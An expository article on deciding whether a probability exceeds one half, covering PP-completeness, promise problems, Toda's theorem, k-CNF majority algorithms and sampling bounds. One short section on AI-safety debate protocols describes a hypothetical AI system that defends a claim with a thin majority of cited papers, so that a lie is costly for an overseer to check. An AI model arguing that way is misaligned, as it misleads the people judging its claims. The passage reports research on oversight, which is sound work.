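# Deciding Whether a Probability Exceeds a Threshold, Exactly and with a Gap

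## Questions about a probability, exact and with a gap

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by the time, memory and randomness a computer needs to solve them. Many of these problems concern probabilities, such as how often a program that flips coins outputs yes, or how likely a network is to stay connected if each of its nodes fails half the time. One way to make such a question precise is to ask whether the probability is above or below a fixed threshold, usually one half. The difficulty depends on how close to the threshold the probability can be. A few hundred trial runs will almost certainly give the right answer if the probability is guaranteed to be well away from the threshold, but if it can be arbitrarily close, every known general method takes exponential time in the worst case.

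A randomized algorithm is a procedure that takes an input and some coin flips. It can flip the coins as it goes, or all of them beforehand, with the same result. The course notes in the University of Waterloo's *Randomized Computation* take the second view: the machine starts with a string of random bits on a separate tape, and everything it does from then on is deterministic. With m flips there are 2^m possible strings, all equally likely, and on each of them the algorithm either accepts (answers yes) or rejects (answers no). Its acceptance probability on a given input is the fraction of strings on which it accepts:

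p = (number of accepting strings) / 2^m

The numerator is a whole number between 0 and 2^m, so p is a multiple of 2^-m, and two different acceptance probabilities can differ by as little as 2^-m. That is about a thousandth with ten coin flips and about 8 × 10^-31 with a hundred, which an ordinary program can do in an instant.

Finding the probability exactly means counting. In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) give the example of a network in which each of n nodes fails independently with probability one half. Every subset of surviving nodes is equally likely, so the probability that a path still leads from the first node to the last is the number of subsets that contain such a path, divided by 2^n.

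The formula "(x1 AND x2) OR x3", whose three variables can each be true or false, is a smaller example that is enough for most purposes. An algorithm sets each variable by a coin flip, evaluates the formula, and accepts if it is true. The formula is true on all four assignments where x3 is true, and on the one assignment where x3 is false but x1 and x2 are both true. It is therefore true on 5 of its 8 assignments, so p is 5/8, or 0.625. That is one assignment more than half, so changing any one of the five from true to false would leave exactly half, which is not a majority.

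The two questions about p differ only in the information the solver has in advance. In the table, ε is a stated distance greater than zero.

| | Exact threshold question | Gapped question |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | nothing about p | p is at least 1/2 + ε or at most 1/2 − ε |
| The answer is yes if | p > 1/2 | p ≥ 1/2 + ε |
| The answer is no if | p ≤ 1/2 | p ≤ 1/2 − ε |
| Any answer will do if | never | p lies strictly between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε |

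Textbooks differ on whether a probability of exactly one half counts as a yes. Arora and Barak count it as one. The choice makes no real difference because the counts are whole numbers. "At least 4 of 8" is the same condition as "more than 3 of 8", and a small adjustment to the algorithm moves the threshold by one.

### Languages and promise problems

Complexity theorists usually represent a yes-or-no problem as a language, the set of all input strings for which the answer is yes. The answer for every other string is no. The exact threshold question can be represented this way, since every formula is either true on more than half of its assignments or not. The gapped question can't, because formulas with p in the middle band are assigned neither answer.

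Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984) named problems of this kind promise problems in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*. Their definition consists of an input, a promise about the input, and a property to decide. An algorithm solves the problem if it decides the property correctly on every input that satisfies the promise. Goldreich (2005), in *On Promise Problems*, prefers to define a promise problem as two disjoint sets, the yes-instances and the no-instances, with all other strings disallowed. A language is then the special case in which the two sets together contain every string.

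When the promise is broken, the algorithm may do anything, including giving different answers on different runs or no answer. Even and colleagues had a practical reason for allowing this. They were studying attacks on ciphers, and an attacker only encounters keys and messages that the cipher really produced. An attack that recovers every genuine message has broken the cipher completely, even if it returns garbage on malformed ones. An ordinary decision problem requires the right answer on malformed inputs too, so it might be hard even when the cipher can be broken, and someone who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the cipher was safe.

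Requiring the algorithm to report a broken promise is sometimes reasonable. Goldreich's example is a problem that begins "given a planar graph", where a program can quickly check that the graph is planar (that it can be drawn flat with no edges crossing). But the same survey also considers problems that begin "given a Hamiltonian graph", meaning a graph with a cycle through every vertex, and checking for such a cycle is itself a hard problem. Checking the promise is also hard for the gapped question. An algorithm that always recognized the middle band could use sampling outside it, and so could decide whether p reaches 1/2 + ε, which is an exact threshold question again with a slightly different threshold.

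The size of the gap is part of the question and has to be chosen before seeing the formula. Goldreich's standard version uses circuits, which generalize formulas, and the promise is that the circuit outputs 1 on at least two thirds of its inputs or 0 on at least two thirds. The formula "(x1 AND x2) OR x3" is true with probability 0.625, so it breaks this promise, and a solver may answer no even though more than half of the assignments make the formula true. If ε is one tenth instead, the formula satisfies the promise and the solver must answer yes.

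A reduction is a procedure that solves one problem by calling a solver for another. Under the convention Goldreich describes, a reduction to a promise problem must reach the right result whatever the solver returns on calls that break the promise.

### The complexity classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the input, such as n^2 or n^3. Complexity theorists treat this as the rough meaning of "efficient". Trying all 2^n assignments of an n-variable formula does not qualify. Six classes matter here:

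- P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm without coins solves in polynomial time. Checking whether a formula holds on one given assignment is in P.
- NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Whether a formula is true on any assignment at all is in NP, since such an assignment is the proof.
- #P, pronounced "sharp P", is a class of functions whose values are whole numbers. Each of them counts the accepting paths of a polynomial-time computation, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula, so for the running example the value is 5.
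- BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third on every input.
- PP is the class of problems that reduce to whether a polynomial-time randomized computation accepts with probability above one half.
- PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting assignments by brute force fits within this limit, because the algorithm can try them one at a time in the same memory and keep a running total.

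Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, sets the first three side by side: P is about finding an answer, NP about verifying one, and #P about counting them. Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*, introduced #P by imagining a machine that "magically" prints the number of its own accepting computations. PP is the yes-or-no relative of #P. Arora and Barak describe it as the most significant bit of the count, which is easy to see in the running example: 5 in binary is 101, and the leading 1 records that the count has reached 4, half of 8. (This is where their rule for ties comes from.)

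BPP is the class with a gap, so the designer of a BPP algorithm has to prove that its acceptance probability is never near the threshold, whatever the input. The Waterloo notes give the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers as an example. The test always accepts a prime and accepts a composite number with probability at most one quarter, so no number produces a probability strictly between one quarter and one. An arbitrary formula or circuit has no such guarantee, and for circuits in general the gap has to be assumed as a promise about the input. Goldreich shows that the gapped question about circuits is complete for the promise version of BPP, meaning that it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The exact threshold question is complete for PP in the same sense.

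### The trouble with "error below one half"

PP differs from BPP by more than a slightly laxer error bound. Reference works often define PP as the class of problems that a randomized algorithm solves in polynomial time with error probability below one half, where the definition of BPP uses one third. Treating the constant as the only difference hides most of what makes PP hard.

BPP's error bound of one third is the same for inputs of every length. The Waterloo notes prove that any other constant strictly between zero and one half gives the same class, because running the algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer reduces the error quickly. PP has no such constant. Lecture notes from the University of Washington point out that its error can depend on the size of the input and come exponentially close to one half.

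A longer version of the running example is the formula "(x1 AND x2 AND … AND x99) OR x100". By the same counting as before, it is true on 2^99 + 1 of its 2^100 assignments, again one more than half. An algorithm that evaluates it on a random assignment and outputs the result gives the right answer, yes, with probability 1/2 + 2^-100. Its error is 1/2 − 2^-100, which is below one half, as the definition requires, but so close to one half that the algorithm is in practice no better than a coin toss.

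Repeating the random trial does not solve the problem. The formula "x100" by itself is true on exactly half of the assignments, so the answer to the exact question is no. It differs from the earlier formula on only one assignment, the one with x1 to x99 true and x100 false. The probability that a million random trials include that assignment is less than one in 10^24. Without it, the trials give the same results for both formulas, so a majority vote over them carries essentially no information about which formula produced them. A person can settle this case by reading the formulas, but nobody knows a shortcut that always works for large, complicated formulas.

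The lecture notes *CSE 203A SP26* (Batubara, 2026) give the same reason for calling PP impractical: no efficient method can tell an acceptance probability of 0.50…001 from 0.5. Repeated runs would eventually separate them, but the number needed can be exponential. The name PP is also confusing, because it stands for "probabilistic polynomial time", which suggests something a computer with a coin could do. Fortnow's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002) argues that the name would suit BPP better and that PP should have been called "Majority-P".

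### Oracles, interactive proofs and debate

So far the solver has worked alone. A weak party can also ask for help, and the theory has standard models for doing so.

An oracle answers an algorithm's questions in one step each, without revealing how it produces the answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use an oracle to represent human judgment, because a training process can collect people's judgments but has no access to the code behind them. They also allow the oracle to be random, so the same question can get different answers. A computation that queries such an oracle has an acceptance probability even if it uses no randomness of its own. Their definition of a correct computation includes a gap, since the computation must accept with probability above two thirds when the answer is yes and below one third when it is no.

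An interactive proof is an exchange in which a weak randomized verifier checks a claim made by a powerful, untrusted prover. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. Their verifier can ask the prover questions, unlike the reader of a written proof, and tolerates a small chance of accepting a false claim. A prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the result of any PSPACE computation, including an exact count.

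Debate is a protocol in which two competing provers argue by exchanging messages for some number of rounds, and a weak judge then reads the exchange and decides. In the AI-safety setting, the provers are AI systems, and the judge can ask the human-judgment oracle a small number of questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, treat debate as a zero-sum game. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that debate relies on two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and proposes going back to a single prover.

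Thin majorities are also hard to check in debates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that defends a claim by saying that 50 of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. An opponent who suspects a lie has to check all 50, because the majority is lost if even one of them is wrong or doesn't support the claim.

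## Why deciding whether a probability exceeds one half is PP-complete

The definition of PP has never set a minimum size for the majority. *Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Turing Machines* (Gill, 1977) defines the output of a coin-flipping machine as the answer that appears with probability greater than one half.

The standard problem for PP is majority satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given formula is true on more than half of its assignments. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, credit Gill and Simon with proving in the mid-1970s that this problem is PP-complete. A fast algorithm for it would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PP.

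### From a computation to a formula

Membership in PP is immediate, since evaluating a formula on a random assignment is already a randomized algorithm of the right kind.

The other half of the proof starts from an arbitrary polynomial-time machine that flips m coins, together with an input. The aim is to construct, in polynomial time, a formula that is true on a majority of its assignments exactly when the machine accepts with probability above one half. Most of the construction follows Stephen Cook's proof that satisfiability is NP-complete. The formula has one variable for each coin flip and many more that record what each memory cell holds at each step. It requires that the record start with the given input, that each step follow from the previous one by the machine's rules, and that the last step accept.

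Once the coin flips are fixed, the run is deterministic, so exactly one record fits them. Each accepting coin sequence therefore extends to exactly one satisfying assignment, and each rejecting sequence extends to none. Fortnow and Reingold, in *PP is Closed Under Truth-Table Reductions*, use Cook's reduction in this form, where the number of satisfying assignments equals the number of accepting paths. The reduction must preserve this number, whereas for NP it would only need to preserve whether the number is zero.

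The running example, "(x1 AND x2) OR x3", shows the remaining problem. A machine might evaluate it in two steps, first storing x1 AND x2 in a memory cell z and then checking z OR x3. The corresponding formula is "(z = (x1 AND x2)) AND (z OR x3)". It still has 5 satisfying assignments, but the fourth variable raises the total number of assignments from 8 to 16. The fraction drops from 5/8 to 5/16, so the satisfying assignments are no longer a majority. Akmal and Williams point out that adding record variables always preserves the number of satisfying assignments but changes the number needed for a majority.

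A second construction moves the target back to one half. Suppose F has n variables and the question is whether it is true on more than s assignments. Let t = 2^n − s, and let G be a formula on the same variables that is true on exactly t assignments. (One way to write G is to read each assignment as a binary number and make G true when the number is below t.) With one new variable w, define

H = (w OR F) AND ((NOT w) OR G)

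H equals F when w is false and G when w is true, so it is true on #F + t assignments, where #F is the number of satisfying assignments of F. Since t = 2^n − s, this count exceeds 2^n, which is half of H's 2^(n+1) assignments, exactly when #F exceeds s. In the example, n and s are both 4, so t is 12 and H is true on 5 + 12 = 17 of its 32 assignments, again one more than half.

This completes the proof of completeness. The same construction also works for thresholds other than one half, turning "is the probability above one tenth?" or "is it above nine tenths?" into a question about a majority.

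### Satisfiability as a majority of one

Setting s to zero links PP to NP, because the question becomes whether F is true on more than zero assignments, which is ordinary satisfiability. G must then be true on every assignment, so H simplifies to "y OR F", where y is the new variable, renamed.

This formula is true on all 2^n assignments where y is true, and on #F of those where y is false. Its probability is

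p = 1/2 + #F / 2^(n+1)

which exceeds one half exactly when F has a satisfying assignment. Since every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, all of NP lies in PP. Krötzsch (2020), in *Complexity Theory*, proves the same inclusion to show students that PP is far from a model of practical efficiency.

If F has a single satisfying assignment, the probability exceeds one half by only 2^-(n+1). The hundred-variable formula "(x1 AND x2 AND … AND x99) OR x100" is an example, with x1 AND x2 AND … AND x99 as F and x100 as y. The difficulty of deciding this formula by random sampling therefore extends to any satisfiability problem whose solutions are rare.

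The strict question ("more than half") and the non-strict one ("at least half") are equally hard for general formulas, because H can move the threshold by one assignment. Akmal and Williams reduce the strict version to the non-strict one in another way, by joining F by AND to the clause "(y1 OR y2 OR … OR yn)" with n new variables. The clause is false on only one setting of those variables, so it lowers the probability by a tiny factor. An exact tie then falls below one half, but a true majority does not. For example, a three-variable formula true on 4 of 8 assignments becomes one true on 28 of 64, while 5 of 8 becomes 35 of 64. The added clause has to contain n variables.

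The equivalence also lets PP handle negations. F is true on at most half of its assignments exactly when NOT F is true on at least half, so deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is also a threshold question.

### From threshold answers to the exact count

A single threshold answer is one bit, but a solver that can choose its thresholds can extract the whole count. The method is binary search. For the running example, whose count lies somewhere from 0 to 8, four questions are enough:

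1. Is the count at least 8? No.
2. Is it at least 4? Yes.
3. Is it at least 6? No.
4. Is it at least 5? Yes, so it is 5.

The formula H converts each of these into a majority question about a slightly larger formula. With n variables the search takes n + 1 questions, so a formula with 100 variables needs 101, although it has about 10^30 assignments.

P^PP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for PP, and P^#P is the corresponding class with an oracle that returns counts. The two classes are equal because an algorithm with the counting oracle can answer any majority question by comparing the count with half the total, and an algorithm with the majority oracle can find any count by binary search. Cook's reduction covers counts of accepting paths as well as counts of assignments. Deciding whether a probability exceeds one half is therefore as hard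 as computing it exactly, up to a polynomial factor in running time.

Finding the probability exactly by binary search requires an oracle for the question without a gap. An oracle for the gapped question may give either answer when the probability is close to the threshold, and nearly all of the search's later questions use thresholds close to the probability.

### Toda's theorem

Counting can solve problems beyond NP, which is the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. An NP question has the form "is there an x such that…", followed by a condition that is quick to check. Questions at the second level have the form "is there an x such that for every y…", such as whether a player has a move that wins against every reply. The hierarchy consists of all levels with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". Formally, each level is NP with an oracle for the level below.

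Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that the whole polynomial hierarchy lies in P^#P, and so in P^PP. A polynomial-time algorithm for majority satisfiability would therefore collapse every level to P, as would P = NP. The theorem is striking because an oracle for exact majorities handles any fixed number of quantifiers, whereas an oracle for NP handles one.

Fortnow (2009), in *A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem*, divides the argument into two halves. The first half replaces quantifiers with randomness and parity questions about whether a formula has an odd number of satisfying assignments. Valiant and Vazirani had found a randomized procedure that turns a formula into a list of formulas. If the original is unsatisfiable, so is every formula on the list. If the original is satisfiable, then with high probability some formula on the list has exactly one satisfying assignment. A parity oracle detects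 that formula because one is odd, so BPP with a parity oracle contains NP.

To reach the higher levels, Fortnow uses two older results. Papadimitriou and Zachos proved that a parity oracle adds no power to a parity computation, and Zachos proved that if BPP contains NP, then it contains the whole hierarchy. These results relativize, meaning that they remain true when every algorithm in them has access to the same oracle. Applying them with a parity oracle shows that BPP with that oracle contains the hierarchy.

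The second half packs the randomness and the parities into one count. For each random string r of q bits there is a number f(r), and the algorithm needs to know for how many strings f(r) is odd. Adding up the f(r) directly loses this information. Fortnow first applies the polynomial

g(m) = 3m^2 − 2m^3

which sends every even number to a multiple of 4 and every odd number to one more than a multiple of 4. For example, g(2) = −4 and g(3) = −27, which is −28 + 1. A second application gives the same pattern with 16 in place of 4, a third with 256, and so on. After roughly log q applications the modulus is larger than 2^q. Every odd f(r) then contributes 1 to the sum and every even one contributes 0, apart from multiples of the modulus, so the remainder of the total is the number that the algorithm wanted.

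### Combining several threshold questions

Gill's paper left open whether PP is closed under intersection. This would mean that, given two formulas, a single threshold question could settle whether both are true on more than half of their assignments.

Evaluating both formulas on independent random assignments and accepting if both are true does not decide whether each has a majority of satisfying assignments. The acceptance probability is the product of the two probabilities, and no threshold for the product works. Two majorities of 0.51 give about 0.26, while 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.36, a larger product even though the second formula has no majority. If the probabilities were guaranteed to be far from one half, repetition could first push them close to 0 or 1, but the definition of PP does not include this guarantee.

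Beigel, Reingold and Spielman finally proved that the answer is yes. Their method works with the margin of a formula, the number of assignments that make it true minus the number that make it false. A small adjustment ensures that the margin is never zero. If a and b are the two margins, then

sign(a) + sign(b) − 1

is positive exactly when both are positive, where sign is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The difficulty is that a machine's margin can be made to follow a polynomial in a and b, provided the degree is modest, and sign is not a polynomial. Beigel and colleagues replaced it with a quotient of two polynomials that stays close to 1 or −1 over the whole range of possible margins.

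Fortnow and Reingold write the quotient out. It starts from

P(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)^2(x − 4)^2 … (x − 2^n)^2

Any positive whole number up to 2^n is within a factor of two of some power of two, so at least one factor of P(x) is much smaller than the matching factor of P(−x). For positive x, P(x) is therefore small compared with P(−x), and for negative x the reverse holds. The quotient

(P(−x)^h − P(x)^h) / (P(−x)^h + P(x)^h)

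is then close to sign(x), and a larger odd number h makes it closer. The division does no harm in the end, because a quotient has the same sign as the product of its numerator and denominator, and PP depends only on the sign.

Fortnow and Reingold extended the method to algorithms that write down polynomially many threshold questions in advance and combine the answers by any polynomial-time rule. A single PP question can replace any such algorithm. The same is true if the algorithm asks its questions in a constant number of rounds. These results do not cover binary search, which needs about n rounds, with each question depending on the last answer. PP is therefore closed under more operations than its definition suggests, but these results do not show that PP equals P^PP.

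Toda's theorem likewise puts the hierarchy in P^PP but leaves open whether the hierarchy lies in PP itself. Toda and Ogiwara (1992) come close to showing that it does. In *Counting Classes Are at Least as Hard as the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, they give a randomized reduction, with exponentially small error, from any problem in the hierarchy to one PP question. In *Counting Complexity*, Fortnow calls Toda's theorem and the closure theorem perhaps the two most important results in the field.

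### Formulas with short clauses

All of this concerns formulas in general. Akmal and Williams found that a large and natural family behaves differently.

A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a set of literals joined by OR. A formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF, is a set of clauses joined by AND, and a k-CNF has at most k literals in each clause. The running example is equivalent to "(x1 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x3)", so it is a 2-CNF. For k-CNFs, satisfiability is NP-complete when k is at least 3, and exact counting is #P-complete even when k is 2. More than a dozen papers mistakenly conjectured or claimed that the majority question is also PP-complete when k is 3, and Williams says in a footnote that he was confused about it too.

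The expectation was wrong. For every fixed width k and every fixed rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1, Akmal and Williams give a deterministic linear-time algorithm that decides whether a k-CNF reaches the threshold. The strict version is different, and so is the version with a single long clause added:

| Clause width | At least half | More than half | At least half, with one extra clause of any length |
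|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | in P | in P | in P |
| 3 | in P | in P | NP-hard |
| any fixed width from 4 up | in P | NP-complete | PP-complete |
| unlimited | PP-complete | PP-complete | PP-complete |

The width-2 case has a simple algorithm. It picks clauses that share no variables until no more will fit. Each is true with probability at most 3/4, independently of the rest, so if it finds three, the probability that the formula is true is at most 27/64, which is below one half, and the answer is no. If only one or two fit, they contain at most four variables, and every other clause contains at least one of these. Each of the at most 16 ways to set these variables leaves clauses with a single literal, which are trivial to count, and adding up the results gives the exact number of satisfying assignments. This is consistent with the hardness of counting for 2-CNFs, because the algorithm stops without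 a count whenever it finds three clauses that share no variables.

At width 3, the same step leaves 2-CNFs, whose satisfying assignments are hard to count, and the algorithm becomes much more complicated. It still works because short clauses restrict which probabilities are possible. One clause with k literals rules out at least a 2^-k fraction of the assignments, so no k-CNF has a probability strictly between 1 − 2^-k and 1. Tantau (2022) proved in *On the Satisfaction Probability of k-CNF Formulas* that a similar interval of impossible probabilities lies directly below every threshold. For 2-CNFs and a threshold of one half, the interval runs from 15/32 to 1/2, so a 2-CNF with a probability below one half falls short by at least 1/32, however many variables it has.

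The "at least half" question about k-CNFs is thus a gapped question whose promise every input satisfies. Tantau notes that ordinary sampling is enough to put it in BPP, and that a known way of removing the randomness then gives linear time. Formulas with clauses of unlimited length have no such gap in their possible probabilities, which include every fraction m/2^e between 0 and 1.

The probabilities of 2-CNF formulas have no gap just above one half. For example, the formula "(x1 AND x2 AND … AND x99) OR x100" is equivalent to a 2-CNF with the 99 clauses "(x1 OR x100)", "(x2 OR x100)" and so on. Adding more clauses of this kind brings the probability arbitrarily close to one half from above. Deciding whether a probability strictly exceeds one half requires separating such formulas from exact ties, and a gap below one half does not help with that.

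At widths 2 and 3, a different algorithm can still decide whether more than half of the assignments satisfy a formula. At width 4, this strict question is NP-complete. Adding a new variable y to every clause of a 3-CNF F produces a 4-CNF, "y OR F", that is true on more than half of its assignments exactly when F is satisfiable, and deciding whether F is satisfiable is NP-complete. The same construction doesn't show hardness at width 3, because it starts from a 2-CNF, whose satisfiability is easy to decide. The strict question remains in NP at larger widths because an algorithm can already decide whether at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula. It remains to find one more satisfying assignment than a tie would allow, and such an assignment is a short proof.

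The proof of PP-completeness fails for short clauses at the step that moves the threshold. That step needs a formula G with exactly t satisfying assignments, and for most values of t no k-CNF has exactly t. Allowing one long clause fixes this, because a clause with j literals is false with probability 2^-j and so can shift the threshold by an exponentially small amount. Akmal and Williams use such a clause to recover full PP-completeness for k ≥ 4. A threshold that shrinks as the formula grows has a similar effect. For example, they cite a proof by Bailey, Dalmau and Kolaitis that deciding whether a 3-CNF on n variables has at least 2^(n/2) satisfying assignments is PP-complete.

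For width 3 and a threshold of one half, Akmal and Williams's linear-time bound has a constant factor above 10^118. They say the analysis is very loose, and Tantau's algorithms are simpler, but knowing that the running time grows linearly with input size does not yet show that the problem can be solved quickly in practice.

### Threshold inference in Bayesian networks

Researchers in artificial intelligence were interested in majority satisfiability because they had used it to prove other problems hard, including inference in Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it directly. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. Threshold inference is the problem of deciding whether the probability that a quantity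 has a particular value is above a fixed level, given the observed values of other quantities. An example is deciding whether a patient with certain symptoms is more likely than not to have a disease.

Any formula can be turned into such a network. For the running example, x1, x2 and x3 become nodes that are true with probability one half, a fourth node is true when x1 and x2 both are, and a fifth is true when the fourth node or x3 is. The fifth node is true with probability 5/8. Majority satisfiability is therefore a special case of deciding whether the last node of a network is more likely true than false. Any formula can be broken down into two-input steps like these, so no node needs more than two arrows pointing to it, and restricting networks to small tables doesn't make the problem easier.

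Observations don't take the problem out of PP. An algorithm can draw random values for the nodes in the order of the arrows, assuming that coin flips can reproduce the table entries exactly. If the values agree with the observations, it accepts when the node of interest has the value in question. If they disagree, it flips a fair coin. Its acceptance probability is

1/2 + Pr[observations] × (Pr[value given observations] − 1/2)

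which is above one half exactly when the conditional probability is. Suppose the observation in the example is that the formula is true. Of the five assignments that remain, x1 is true on three, so its conditional probability is 3/5, and the algorithm accepts with probability 9/16. The margin has shrunk from 1/10 to 1/16, and it shrinks much further when the observations are improbable, which causes difficulties for approximate inference too.

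Threshold inference is thus PP-complete in general, but one restricted case with short clauses can be solved in polynomial time. Akmal and Williams consider the probability of a formula F given observations described by a formula G, where the variables are independent fair coin flips. If F is a 3-CNF and G only fixes the values of individual variables, their algorithm decides in polynomial time whether this conditional probability reaches a fixed threshold. If G can be any 3-CNF, deciding whether the observations are possible at all is already NP-hard.

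## How sampling answers the question when there is a gap

The proofs that the exact threshold question is PP-complete rely on probabilities that can come within one assignment of one half. If the probability p is instead guaranteed to be at least a distance ε from one half, a two-step algorithm finds which side it is on:

1. Run the computation m times on the same input, with fresh coin flips each time. (From here on, m is the number of runs, not the number of coin flips.)
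2. Answer yes if more than half of the runs accept, and no otherwise.

Suppose p is at least 1/2 + ε, and let q = 1 − p. The algorithm errs if at most half of the runs accept. A particular sequence of results with k acceptances has probability p^k q^(m−k). Since p is larger than q, no sequence with k ≤ m/2 has a probability above (pq)^(m/2). There are at most 2^m such sequences, so

error ≤ 2^m (pq)^(m/2) = (4pq)^(m/2)

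When p is exactly 1/2 + ε, 4pq equals 1 − 4ε², and a larger p makes it smaller. Since 1 − x is never more than exp(−x),

error ≤ (1 − 4ε²)^(m/2) ≤ exp(−2mε²)

The same argument, with acceptance and rejection swapped, covers p ≤ 1/2 − ε. Therefore, m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) is enough to keep the error below δ.

| Distance from one half | Runs for 1% error | Runs for an error of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
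| 0.1 | 231 | 691 |
| 0.01 | 23,026 | 69,078 |
| 0.001 | about 2.3 million | about 6.9 million |
| 2^-100 | about 3.7 × 10^60 | about 1.1 × 10^61 |

The bound somewhat overestimates the number of runs needed. At a distance of 0.1, about 130 runs already bring the error down to 1%. The running example, "(x1 AND x2) OR x3", has p = 5/8, which is 1/8 above one half, so 148 runs are enough. The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables, so 148 runs would also be enough for a formula with a million variables that is true on 5/8 of its assignments.

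The last row of the table gives the distance for "(x1 AND x2 AND … AND x99) OR x100". That formula has only about 1.3 × 10^30 assignments, so trying each one once would be far quicker than sampling. In general, a distance of 2^-n requires about 2.3 × 4^n runs, which is more than the square of the number of assignments.

The number of runs stays polynomial if the gap shrinks slowly enough as the input grows. For example, if ε = 1/n^c for a fixed c, the algorithm needs about 2.3 × n^(2c) runs, but if ε = 2^-n, it needs exponentially many.

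### Reducing the error

Achieving a small error δ takes far fewer samples than handling a small distance from the threshold, because the number of samples m grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The acceptance probability of a BPP algorithm is always at least 1/6 away from one half, so repeating the algorithm about 12.5n times on an n-bit input brings the error down to 2^-n. For a 100-bit input, 1,248 runs bring the error below 10^-30.

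Leonard Adleman found in 1978 that an error this small makes the randomness almost unnecessary. A few more runs reduce the error to below 2^-n on each input of length n. There are 2^n such inputs, so the fractions of coin sequences that fail on each of them add up to less than one. At least one coin sequence therefore gives the right answer on every input of that length, and a circuit with this sequence built in needs no coins. The argument doesn't give a fast way to find the sequence.

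### Why fewer samples are not enough

A cleverer rule than majority vote would not reduce the number of runs by much. Suppose p is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favor of the higher value by (1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is about 1 + 4ε, and each rejection divides them by the same factor. The change in the odds therefore depends only on the lead of acceptances over rejections, and in m runs chance alone typically produces a lead of about √m in either direction. With ε = 0.01 and 100 runs, a typical lead of ten only shifts the odds from even to about 3 to 2.

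Strong evidence requires ε√m to be at least around one, so m must be at least of order 1/ε². By a standard inequality from information theory, any rule that errs at most 1% of the time in both cases needs at least about 0.4/ε² runs when ε is small. Majority vote achieves this error rate with 2.3/ε² runs, so no rule can achieve it with less than about a sixth as many.

A similar limit applies to an algorithm that can choose where to look. Suppose there are N hidden bits, each query reveals one of them, and the task is to find out whether ones or zeros are in the majority. Let N be odd, and arrange (N − 1)/2 ones, (N − 1)/2 zeros and one deciding bit in random order. An algorithm that makes Q queries finds the deciding bit with probability Q/N. If it misses, the bits it has read are equally likely whichever way the majority goes, so it can only guess. Its probability of being right is at most

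1/2 + Q/(2N)

Keeping the error to one third therefore takes at least N/3 queries, and keeping it to 1% takes reading at least 98% of the bits. A gap removes the dependence on N. If the fraction of ones is at least 0.1 away from one half, reading 231 randomly chosen positions gives an error below 1%, whether N is a thousand or 10^30. For the same reason, the sample in an opinion poll doesn't have to grow with the population.

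A formula with n variables has 2^n truth values, one per assignment, so an algorithm that only evaluates the formula on assignments of its choice needs exponentially many evaluations to settle the exact threshold question. This does not prove that PP differs from BPP, because an algorithm can also read the formula, as the linear-time algorithms for short clauses do. The query bound does give an oracle relative to which the two classes differ. But the classes are equal relative to an oracle for a PSPACE-complete problem, so a proof that PP differs from BPP cannot relativize.

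### The promise version of BPP

PromiseBPP, the promise version of BPP, is the class of promise problems that a polynomial-time randomized algorithm solves with error at most one third on every yes-instance and every no-instance. The gapped question about circuits is in this class because evaluating the circuit once on a random input is such an algorithm.

The gap problem is complete for PromiseBPP because every problem in PromiseBPP reduces to it. Once an input x is fixed, the answer of the problem's algorithm depends only on its coin flips, and a polynomial-size circuit can compute that answer from them. The fraction of inputs on which the circuit outputs 1 equals the probability that the algorithm accepts x, so the gap is preserved.

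This proof needs circuits because the formulas in the PP-completeness proof have extra variables, and a long computation requires so many of them that the gap becomes exponentially small. The small gap is not a problem in the PP proof, which moves the threshold afterwards and works with any margin.

Nobody has found a complete problem for BPP itself. Every problem in BPP reduces to deciding whether a given program accepts a given input, within a given time limit, with probability at least two thirds. But this problem also includes programs whose probability is just below two thirds, which makes it an exact threshold question and PP-complete. Allowing only programs that have a gap on every input doesn't solve this, because no algorithm can tell which programs these are. This difficulty doesn't arise for PP, because every polynomial-time randomized program defines a problem in PP, whatever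 its acceptance probabilities are.

Another idea is to turn the gapped question into a language by assigning an answer to every input in the middle band. Miloschewsky, Podder and Rudolph (2026), in *Promises should be taken seriously*, call such a language a completion and warn against assuming that it is as easy as the promise problem. The exact threshold question is itself one completion of the gapped question. For BQP, the quantum-computing counterpart of BPP, they describe an oracle relative to which no completion of a complete promise problem lies in the class. A proof that BPP has no complete problem would be a major result, since it would imply that P and BPP differ. (If they were equal, nearly every problem in P would be complete for BPP.)

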